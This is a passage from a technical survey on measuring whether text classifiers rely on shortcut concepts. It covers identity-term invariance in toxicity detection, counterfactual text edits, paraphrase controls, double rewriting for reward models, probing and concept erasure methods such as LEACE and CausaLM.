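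| Sentence | Ordinary training | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The ordinary classifier's predictions for this pair cannot be justified, and the pair is the clearest argument for invariance between groups. But invariance is not enough, because with the placeholder both sentences get the same prediction and are classified as toxic.

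"That's so gay" is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight", because people often use "gay" as an insult and hardly ever use "straight" as one. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that giving both sentences the same prediction could harm the more vulnerable group.

They tried applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments to avoid enforcing equality on such pairs. Most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because it attacks a particular group. There are exceptions, since replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" can make a harmless comment toxic.

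Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments had little effect. Swapping identity terms in toxic comments changed predictions by an average of 0.241 with ordinary training but only 0.029 with the restricted penalty, nearly as low as the 0.010 from penalising all comments. The penalty had made the model's vectors for the identity terms almost alike, so the model could no longer tell the groups apart in toxic comments either.

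The chance that a toxic comment scored higher than a non-toxic one was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so overall performance was nearly unchanged. But among toxic comments with identity terms, the version with the strongest penalty missed 83 that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual, so asymmetry explains about a third of the new misses. The ordinary classifier may have caught some of the others only because it treated the identity term as a sign of toxicity.

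In *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues tried to find the asymmetric pairs automatically. They used GPT-2 to compute each sentence's probability and applied the penalty only to swaps that made the sentence at least as probable as the original. A sentence about terrorism that mentions Muslims would likely become less probable with another group's name, so the penalty would not apply to that swap. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) uses the same rule.

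On posts from a white supremacist forum, the filter gave better results than restricting the penalty to non-hateful posts. Its F1 score was 49.6, compared with 46.8, though ordinary training reached 53.4. The average difference on simple test sentences, where the group should not matter, was 0.04, compared with 0.07. However, the difference on stereotyped sentences, which the filter was supposed to preserve, also fell to 0.04, from 0.50 with ordinary training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest this is partly because stereotypes are not always hateful. The model may also have lost the ability to tell the groups apart, as in the earlier experiment.

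The filter also tends to exempt swaps to groups that people seldom mention, because GPT-2 gives lower probabilities to rare words, and it makes a group's equal treatment depend on the language model's own stereotypes.

### Protected attributes

The case for strict invariance is strongest for attributes such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Lower accuracy is a weaker objection there, because the test data may contain the bias that the developer wants to remove. Anthis and Veitch prove that in some settings the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate predictor in an unbiased population. This holds if the bias comes from selection on the predictors, or from selection on the label when the labels are equally common in both populations. In these cases, the apparent loss of accuracy comes from testing on biased data.

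They give no such simple guarantee for measurement error in the labels. That may apply to toxicity labels if raters judge comments about some groups more harshly than others.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups differently can be fair. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded identical treatment. Yet American law allows a synagogue to consider religion when hiring an executive director, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also argue that calling a Muslim a terrorist can do more harm than saying the same of someone whose group does not face that stereotype. On this view, a system that ranks comments by harm should sometimes change its prediction when the group mentioned changes.

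Researchers tested ten language models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which required the model to distinguish between groups. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising real differences. After such prompts, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it. The models date from 2024 and were answering questions rather than classifying texts, so these results are only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers.

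Wang and colleagues suggest that identical treatment became the standard partly because it is easy to test and lets researchers ignore context. That convenience also counts in its favour, since when they prompted models to distinguish between groups, the models also did so more often where they should not. For toxicity classifiers, Garg and colleagues probably take the most defensible position, requiring invariance between groups except where a swap changes the right answer. People would have to identify those exceptions case by case, since neither of the automatic rules preserved them.

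## Measuring a concept's effect by editing the text

The obvious way to test whether a classifier uses the concept of food is to rewrite a review without mentioning food and compare the predictions for the two versions. If the rewrite changes nothing else, the difference is the effect of food on the prediction for that review. But rewriting nearly always changes something else, and much of the research since 2019 has been about how to deal with that.

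### One review and the average over many

As before, $X(1)$ is a review with food, $X(0)$ is the same review without it, and $f$ is the predicted probability of "positive". The concept effect for one text is

$$f(X(1)) - f(X(0))$$

and the average concept effect is the mean of these differences over all texts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X(1)) - f(X(0))\,]$$

The gap between groups of texts looks similar but compares different reviews with one another:

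$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid Z = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid Z = 0\,]$$

The table gives predictions for four invented reviews and for edited versions of them. Predictions for the original reviews are in bold.

| Review | With food | Without food | Effect of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a restaurant, mentions food | **0.95** | 0.91 | +0.04 |
| Complaint about a restaurant, mentions food | **0.35** | 0.15 | +0.20 |
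| Praise for a hotel, no food | 0.90 | **0.80** | +0.10 |
| Complaint about an airline, no food | 0.10 | **0.20** | −0.10 |

The average effect is 0.06, while the group gap, which uses only the bold figures, is 0.65 − 0.50, or 0.15. More than half of the gap therefore comes from other differences between the reviews, such as how strongly the customers expressed themselves. Holding the true label fixed does not reduce the gap, which is 0.15 among the favourable reviews and 0.15 among the complaints, so Bias@C would be 30 points.

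The average effect also hides differences between the reviews. Mentioning food raises three predictions and lowers the fourth, and the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 0.11. The average effect is 0.12 for the two reviews that already mention food and zero for the two that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, warn that there is no reason to expect these two averages to agree. An analyst who only deletes mentions of food would therefore report an effect of 0.12, while one who only adds them would report none.

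### From coloured bars to restaurant reviews

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined the average effect for image classifiers in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. In one demonstration, they trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars coloured red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar didn't change the prediction and the concept effect was zero. An older method called TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal vectors that corresponds to the concept, scored the importance of colour at 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were correlated in the data.

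Editing a photograph of a street is harder than recolouring a bar, so the team also trained a generative model to redraw images with one concept changed. They note that the effect depends on how the new image is made. For example, pasting a car into a photograph is a different intervention from photographing a street with cars driving on it. Text has the same ambiguity, as the two ways of removing a negation showed.

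*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large text benchmark with human edits, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues later used for their Bias@C experiments. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable. They asked crowd workers to change one aspect of each review (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned, and to leave everything else as it was. Given "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", for example, a worker might call the lobster terrible or not mention it. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts in all. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

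The benchmark was designed to test explanation methods, which try to estimate a concept's effect on a classifier without seeing the edited texts. As a baseline, the team used the classifier's prediction for another original review that seemed to have the desired combination of aspects. Most of the published methods did no better than this baseline, and the group gap was one of those that did worse.

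In CEBaB, the concept is the customer's opinion of the food, which should affect the rating, so the correct effect isn't zero. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in people's ratings and then in a fine-tuned BERT's.

| Aspect | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

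BERT's responses to food and noise align well with people's, but its response to service is 45% larger. Abraham and colleagues still consider the two sets of figures well aligned. The larger response to service may be mild over-reliance, which a test for zero effect could not distinguish from legitimate use. The comparison is rough because the human figures also cover reviews from the training set.

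The same data show that an average can hide a model's reliance on whether food is mentioned. Removing a negative remark about food raised BERT's rating by 1.00 stars, and removing a positive one lowered it by 0.82. If both kinds of remark were equally common, the average effect of removing food would be only 0.09 stars.

### Language models as editors

Crowd workers are slow and expensive. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edits instead. On CEBaB, these edits predicted the effects of the human edits better than matching, which searches a collection for a similar text that already has the desired concept. But matching can be up to 1,000 times faster.

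They also set a minimum standard for any such method, which they call order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one concept's effect above another's, the first concept's true effect must also be larger. They prove that edits meet this standard if the average prediction for the edited texts equals the average under a true intervention. No method that uses only observed texts can meet it in every case, because there could always be a hidden common cause that reverses the order of the true effects and leaves the observed texts the same.

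An editor who changes a concept in a text needs to know what else may change. The rule from causal inference is to hold fixed the common causes of the concept and the text, and to let the concept's consequences change. The earlier classifier responds only to emphasis, so the effect of food depends on where a review's gushing tone comes from. If it comes from the customer's temperament, the editor should keep it when removing the mention of food, and the effect of food is zero. If it comes from the meal, the edited review should be milder, and food has an effect of 10 points on the favourable reviews in that example.

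This second figure is the total effect, which includes all the consequences of changing the concept. To measure the direct effect, the editor also holds those consequences fixed, and the figure returns to zero. The direct effect is often the relevant one for questions about shortcuts. An employer checking whether a classifier penalises women will usually want to compare two applicants with the same work experience, even if gender affected how they got it. Counterfactual invariance, however, is defined using the text as it would have been if the concept had been different, including any consequences of that change.

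Recent studies check edits more strictly than early ones did. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus change every sign of gender in a biography, including names in e-mail addresses, and then had Claude Sonnet judge the result. Ravuru and Srivastava reject edits that merely swap a suspect word for a synonym and return them to the editing model with an explanation. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a study of how language models combine concepts, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues kept an edit only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. The instructions in *RewardExplainer* (2026) even require the editor to preserve the original's mistakes. These checks catch only the changes that the judging model looks for, so a rewrite can pass all of them and still be smoother than the original.

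### Counterfactual texts from a known causal model

Human edits are themselves guesses at what the customer would have written. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get around this by inventing the process that produces the texts, so that the counterfactual text follows from the process. They built three datasets:

- interviews with nurses, to predict whether the nurse has experienced violence at work
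- forum posts about symptoms, to predict the disease
- personal statements by job applicants, to predict how well qualified they are

In each dataset, equations determine the concepts, and GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses them. The department in which a nurse works, for instance, is

$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

limited to the range from 0 to 3. Here $G$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, $R$ is a code for race (0 for African American) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Take an African American man with $\varepsilon = 0.7$. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To find the counterfactual, change $G$ to 0 and keep the noise as it was. The sum is now 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o writes the interview again for a woman in intensive care, with the same invented background and the same outline of questions.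 One of the published pairs of interviews differs in exactly this way.

GPT-4o always generated the most probable next word, because random sampling could have turned the second text into a different story. Thirteen people checked a sample of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values. On average, they rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both.

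The team then compared ways of estimating a concept's effect on five models. Three were small models fine-tuned on the data, and two were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, used without fine-tuning. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often the method ordered two effects correctly, as a share of all comparisons. Guessing would score roughly 0.5.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
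|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a model fine-tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's vectors (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Language-model edits had done best on CEBaB, but they did little better than guessing at the order. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by the similar way people and language models edit, changing as little as possible. A language model can therefore score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, even if its edits don't match the process that produced the text.

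That is probably right, but edits can still be useful. The editor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had no access to the invented equations. It had no information that changing the nurse's gender should also change the department, so it had little chance of reproducing the total effect. The direct effect may be easier to reproduce, but LIBERTy did not test for it. The best matching method also had an advantage because it used a fine-tuned DeBERTa to judge similarity. Its error was 0.16 when the model under study was another fine-tuned DeBERTa, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o.

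In a smaller comparison on the job applications, the team told the editor which concepts were common causes and which were consequences. This gave an error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for telling it to hold every other concept fixed. Puzzlingly, the team still describes the first instruction as the best and used it for the main results. So there is little evidence here that explaining the causal graph to an editor helps, however sound the rule is in theory.

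LIBERTy also measures how sensitive each model is to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels. The last column gives the effect of the equations themselves on the true label.

| Concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.19 | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
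| Violence: age | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Applicants: race | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Applicants: gender | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Applicants: age | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that the two language models not trained on the task data react less to race, gender and age, and suggest that their developers trained them to do so. Most of the scores fit this conclusion, but GPT-4o has the highest score for race in the violence data. A simpler explanation for the low scores is that neither model had seen the training data, so neither could have learned that the label depends on these attributes in the invented world. A high score does not show that a model responded to race itself, because changing a nurse's race can also change her licence, department and seniority.

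### Every edit also changes the wording

If a classifier's prediction changes when an editor turns "he" into "she" throughout a patient's history, the cause may be the change of gender or the change of wording, since language models often react to harmless changes of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every edit a compound treatment because it changes both the concept and the words that express it. The effect of "gender" is well defined only if every wording of the change has the same effect on the model, which is usually not the case.

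An example of the problem comes from 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender is irrelevant. Swapping the gender changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 14.9% of the questions, while paraphrasing a sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27), but without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% would look like serious bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 7.4% of the questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

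A fair comparison needs paraphrases that change as much of the text as the gender swap does. When Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether a patient could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text altered 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure what fraction of the tokens (words or word fragments) the gender swap changed, then give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changes the same fraction to within half a percentage point. In one case the swap had changed a single token, and the matched paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

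For each text $i$, the test then compares how far the two edits moved the model:

$$\Delta_i = d(\text{original}, \text{gender swap}) - d(\text{original}, \text{paraphrase})$$

where $d$ is a measure of the difference between two predictions. The concept has a detectable effect of its own if the average of $\Delta_i$ is clearly above zero.

The team used this test to re-examine MedPerturb, a study which had reported that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence doctors. The new analysis covered 100 patient histories and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language or added colourful language. With five measures and two Llama 3.1 models, there were 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful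 language and the smaller model. Even these 5 are a little doubtful, because colourful rewrites often changed more than half of the tokens, while the paraphrases sometimes changed far fewer.

An edit's effect on the answers needs to be compared with a paraphrase's effect as well as with chance. The Llama models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary even when the question stays the same. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edits changed the answers by more than this random variation, but in 12 of those 14, they changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did.

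These null results do not show that the models ignore gender. A sample of 100 histories is small, and a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, so the gender swap must have a larger effect to be distinguished from a paraphrase. The test did easily detect the effect of the swap when the question was whether the patient was male, where it reversed 87% of the smaller model's answers.

Comparing only the sizes of prediction changes also ignores their direction, which matters for shortcuts. Suppose paraphrasing raises half of the predictions by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, while a gender swap lowers every prediction by 5. Both edits change the predictions by the same amount, but only the gender swap puts one group at a disadvantage. None of the five measures in the medical tests would detect such a consistent shift towards yes or no.

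### Probabilities, flips and a bias that survived

The simplest measure of change is how often the label flips. It does not count changes that stay on one side of the boundary between labels, such as a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. No label flips in the four invented reviews above, although one prediction moves by 20 points.

Yang and colleagues prefer measures that compare the probabilities themselves, in particular the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, it is

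$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely opposite ones, and is 0.021 when a predicted probability drops from 0.95 to 0.85. In simulations with moderate effects, tests based on this divergence usually detected the effect, while tests based on label flips detected it barely more often than they raised false alarms. Analysts can use the divergence only if they have access to the model's probabilities.

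The gender bias that remained after the comparison appeared in a task much closer to ordinary text classification. The team gave two Qwen3 models biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked for the person's occupation. Because they expected the edit to shift the answers in a particular direction, they could estimate the average shift instead of only its size. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Paraphrasing could not account for this shift, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

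Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 would reduce a probability of 0.50 to 0.38 and one of 0.95 to 0.92. In practice, a shift of this size rarely mattered because the models were so confident that their log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more labels than paraphrasing did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on the 8-billion-parameter model was still significant when measured by probabilities, but no longer when measured by label flips.

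So the bias is real but has little effect on these labels, though it could matter more for a less confident classifier.

### Rewriting the rewrite

Paraphrasing shows how much of a change could be due to wording. Reber and colleagues instead try to remove the influence of wording from the estimate. They studied reward models, but the method works for any program that turns a text into a number.

When language models rewrite a text to change one concept, they also correct other things, which can distort the measured effect. In one experiment, the concept was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typing errors only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests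 that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. That version also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

In general, for a text $x$ that has the concept, the estimate is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(x, 0))$$

where $R$ is the score and $\text{Re}(x, 0)$ is the text rewritten without the concept. For a text that lacks the concept, the editor first adds it and then removes it. Averaging over many texts gives the average concept effect.

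To see why the errors cancel, suppose the score is the sum of two parts, $g$ and $h$, where $g$ depends on the concept and on features that rewriting leaves alone, and $h$ depends on features that rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling. The first rewrite scores $g(0) + h(\xi_1)$ and the second scores $g(1) + h(\xi_2)$, where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the accidental features of the two versions. If these features have the same distribution in both, $h(\xi_1)$ and $h(\xi_2)$ have the same average, so the average difference between the scores is $g(1) - g(0)$, the effect of the concept. The original text's accidental features come from a different distribution, so comparing it with a single rewrite leaves an error that does not average out.

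This argument assumes that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their influence on the score does not depend on the concept. The second assumption is more plausible for log-odds than for probabilities, because a correction that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds changes a probability of 0.50 much more than one of 0.95.

For a concept such as food, the first assumption is the weak point. Adding food usually lengthens the review by a sentence and removing it shortens the review, so the change in length depends on the direction of the edit and will not cancel. When ChatGPT added food to a zoo review, it also added a remark about "a small cafe with limited choices". If the editor tends to add such complaints along with food and remove them along with it, rewriting twice will attribute their effect to the food. The method works best for unintended changes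 that the editor makes in every rewrite, such as correcting spelling.

Reber and colleagues tested the method in two cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first test, as they added more typing errors to the reviews that start with a vowel, the group gap and the single rewrite both moved away from zero, but the double rewrite stayed close to it. The second test measured the effect of film review length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. The group gap grew as more of the long reviews in the test set were positive, although the classifier had not changed. The single rewrite gave small effects that drifted slightly downwards, while the double rewrite stayed near zero without drifting.

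The true effects are not known for real reward models, but the estimates depended heavily on the method. Group gaps were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The researchers suggest that the often-reported preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of comparing groups. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to the double-rewrite method, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

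Rewriting twice estimates an average effect, so it does not replace the matched paraphrase. The average can be zero for the classifier that treats restaurant and airline reviews in opposite ways, because the opposite effects can cancel out.

### What an edit-based test can certify

If a classifier's predictions for a text and its edited version differ at all, the classifier is not exactly invariant to that edit. Attributing the difference to the concept also requires either a larger change than matched paraphrases produce or a consistent shift in one direction that rewriting errors cannot explain.

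Passing the test can show only that a classifier reacts to food about as much as it reacts to wording in general. If paraphrases move its predictions by an average of 4 points, removing food will probably move them by about 4 points even if the classifier doesn't use food, so an analyst can't show that the classifier is invariant to within 1 point on every review. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee will first have to make the classifier less sensitive to wording.

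A non-significant result is even weaker evidence, since a test on few texts may miss a large effect. An analyst can learn more by setting a tolerance, counting the texts whose predictions change by more than that, and calculating an upper limit for their share. Suppose the analyst removes mentions of food from 300 randomly chosen reviews and no prediction changes by more than 5 points. If the true share of reviews with larger changes were $q$, the probability of this result would be $(1-q)^{300}$, which falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds 1%. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that this kind of edit would change the prediction by more than 5 points for at most 1% of such reviews.

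The limit applies only to the edits the analyst used. The results from LIBERTy suggest that a classifier can respond quite differently to a minimal edit than to the text that a changed concept would have produced.

It also applies only to the mix of reviews the sample came from. If 6 of the 300 reviews were about airlines, the same calculation for airline reviews alone gives an upper limit of 39%. A classifier with a strong food shortcut in a third of its airline reviews could therefore pass, and the developer would find out only when more airline reviews arrived.

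## Correlated with the label, encoded in the model, or used by it

Editing hundreds of reviews takes work, so analysts often begin with evidence that is easier to gather. They count how often food appears with praise in the training data, or check whether a model's internal vectors differ between reviews that mention food and reviews that don't. Neither result proves a food shortcut, because the model's prediction may not depend on food. A concept may predict the label in the data, be encoded in the model's internal representation, or affect the model's output, and any of these can be true without the others.

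Suppose angry customers often type in capitals. Capitals then predict the label "negative", but the "uncased" version of BERT converts text to lower case before processing it, so its representation cannot encode capitalization.

A representation can also contain a concept that the output hardly depends on. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to recognise the mood of a person described in a short sentence. The person's name suggested their race, and a separate classifier could accurately predict it from BERT's vectors. But when race and mood were uncorrelated in the training data, changing the race shifted the probabilities of the five moods by a total of only 0.014.

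Gender was also uncorrelated with mood in that experiment's training data, but changing it shifted the model's predicted probabilities by 0.086. The model was therefore using gender, presumably because of what BERT had learned before that training. Counting how often gender and mood labels occurred together in the training data would not have revealed this.

### Counting patterns and labels

The odds ratio of 2.86 given earlier for "never" in MultiNLI is for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never", according to Ravuru and Srivastava's results tables. They computed it on about 1,500 sentence pairs. These counts, calculated from their published percentages, give nearly the same ratio.

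| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 140 |
| No negation word | 342 | 860 |

The odds of "contradiction" are 158/140 (1.13) with a negation word and 342/860 (0.40) without one, an odds ratio of 2.84.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Zhou, Xu and colleagues used to match words with concepts, can also match features with labels:

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{negation})}{P(\text{contradiction})} = \log\frac{0.530}{0.333} = 0.46$$

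When a label makes up a third of the data, its PMI with any feature can't exceed $\log 3$, or 1.10. The odds ratio has no upper limit, so it can be very large for a rare feature with few exceptions.

The pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 ("always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) is an example of this. The published rates imply that it occurred in about six of the 1,500 pairs, five of them contradictions, which gives an odds ratio of about 10.1. One more exception would have halved the ratio to 5.0, and with no exceptions it would have been infinite. Six pairs drawn at random would include at least five contradictions about 1.8% of the time. Such a result is unlikely for a single pattern, but much more likely to turn up in a search through hundreds.

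### Probes and erasure

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of another model. To probe for food, an analyst runs labelled reviews through the model, records a vector $v$ for each, and trains a linear classifier to predict from $v$ whether the review mentions food. High accuracy on new reviews shows that the vectors contain information that correlates with mentions of food.

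Concept erasure removes the directions that reveal a concept. If the probe's weights are $w$, the simplest method replaces each vector with

$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

so that the probe gets the same score for every text. Another probe may still find the concept in what remains, so null-space projection repeats the two steps until no linear probe succeeds. Some researchers take a drop in the model's accuracy after erasure as evidence that the model used the concept, a test known as amnesic probing.

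This reasoning assumes that the probe relies on the concept alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may also rely on other features, even when the concept's features would let it classify every text correctly. Suppose a model represents each review by two numbers, one for food and one for opinion. They usually have the same sign, and when they don't, the food number happens to be large.

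| Review | Food | Opinion | Opinion after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with food | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Complaint, no food | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complaint, with food | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Praise, no food | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| Praise, a lot about food | 3 | 1 | −1 |

The sign of the food number is enough to tell whether a review mentions food. A probe that uses only this number separates the two groups with a margin of 1, which is the distance from its dividing line to the closest review. A probe that gives food and opinion equal weight is just as accurate and has a margin of 1.41. Training tends to favour large margins, so it produces the mixed probe.

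Erasing this probe's direction replaces the opinion number with half the difference between opinion and food. A sentiment classifier that used only opinion, and so had no food shortcut, now receives an input of zero for the two most common kinds of review. It also labels the last review negative because the customer wrote so much about food. A second round of erasure would remove the only remaining direction and leave nothing to classify with.

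Kumar and colleagues looked for this damage in classifiers trained on texts that all had the same value of the concept. These classifiers should not have used the concept, so erasing it should have had no effect. In MultiNLI, with negation as the concept, null-space projection reduced them to random guessing at every level of correlation between concept and label except zero. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all these classifiers relied on the concept.

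Stopping the erasure early is not a safe remedy. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the concept was sentence length. Length and label agreed in 80% of the sentences. When the erasure stopped at the first drop in accuracy, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 points, which was more than before the erasure.

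They found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that a probe fails to predict the concept from it. This method reduced but didn't eliminate reliance on negation in MultiNLI, made no significant difference on the tweets, and caused a classifier that had ignored the concept to start using it. The probe's accuracy can't reveal such failures. If food and opinion agree in 80% of the reviews, a probe for food can be right 80% of the time using a representation that encodes opinion but not food.

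The proofs assume a fixed representation in which the concept and the task have separate features. The experiments did not need this assumption, and they support testing any erasure method first on a classifier known not to use the concept.

### LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, uses a single projection to stop linear predictors from recovering a concept. It relies on a result, described by Lemberger and Saillenfest, that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess exactly when the covariance between the representation and the concept is zero. Among the projections that make this covariance zero, LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least in mean square. A formula gives this projection, so LEACE is fast and needs no trained probe or repeated rounds. It does not protect against nonlinear predictors.

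Erasing a concept that is correlated with the label still changes information about the label. Suppose food and opinion are each 1 or −1 and agree in 80% of the reviews, giving a correlation of 0.6. For these two numbers, the LEACE formula sets food to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the original food value from opinion.

| Review | Share | Opinion before | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, with food | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
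| Praise, no food | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Complaint, with food | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Complaint, no food | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The average is now zero both with and without food, as LEACE guarantees. But a classifier that uses only opinion, which gave all praise the same score before the erasure, now scores praise lower when the review mentions food. LEACE makes the averages with and without food equal over all texts, a weak form of demographic parity. In an anti-causal task, an invariant classifier should instead have equal averages among texts with the same label, as this one did before the erasure. If food and opinion were uncorrelated, the formula would leave opinion unchanged. This may be why Joshi and colleagues could erase a planted "!!", which they had made uncorrelated with the label, almost without loss.

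Erasing shortcuts from a model can greatly reduce its accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase shortcuts from BERT, its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points.

### Estimating use from inside the model

When nobody can edit the text convincingly, changing the representation may be the only option. *CausaLM* does this by continuing BERT's training with two extra tasks. The first is to predict the concept under study, such as gender, but with the gradient reversed, so that BERT's vectors become less useful for predicting it. The second is to predict a control concept, such as race, with normal training, so that BERT keeps that information. Feder, Oved and colleagues then train one classifier on ordinary BERT and one on the altered version, and measure how much their predictions differ.

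They could check this estimate against real edits that swapped names and pronouns or deleted adjectives. The table gives the total change in label probabilities, averaged over texts.

| Concept and training data | Real edits | CausaLM | Group gap | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strongly correlated | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
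| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, strongly correlated | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |
| Adjectives, balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives, strongly correlated | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |

CausaLM's estimates are within 0.04 of the real effects, which is accurate enough to find a strong shortcut, but its estimate for race in the balanced data is three times too high. Null-space projection makes race appear to matter greatly there, when it hardly matters. Feder, Oved and colleagues suspect that the projection also removes information about other concepts, which agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found. The group gap does badly partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out, whereas the other columns average the size of the change in each text.

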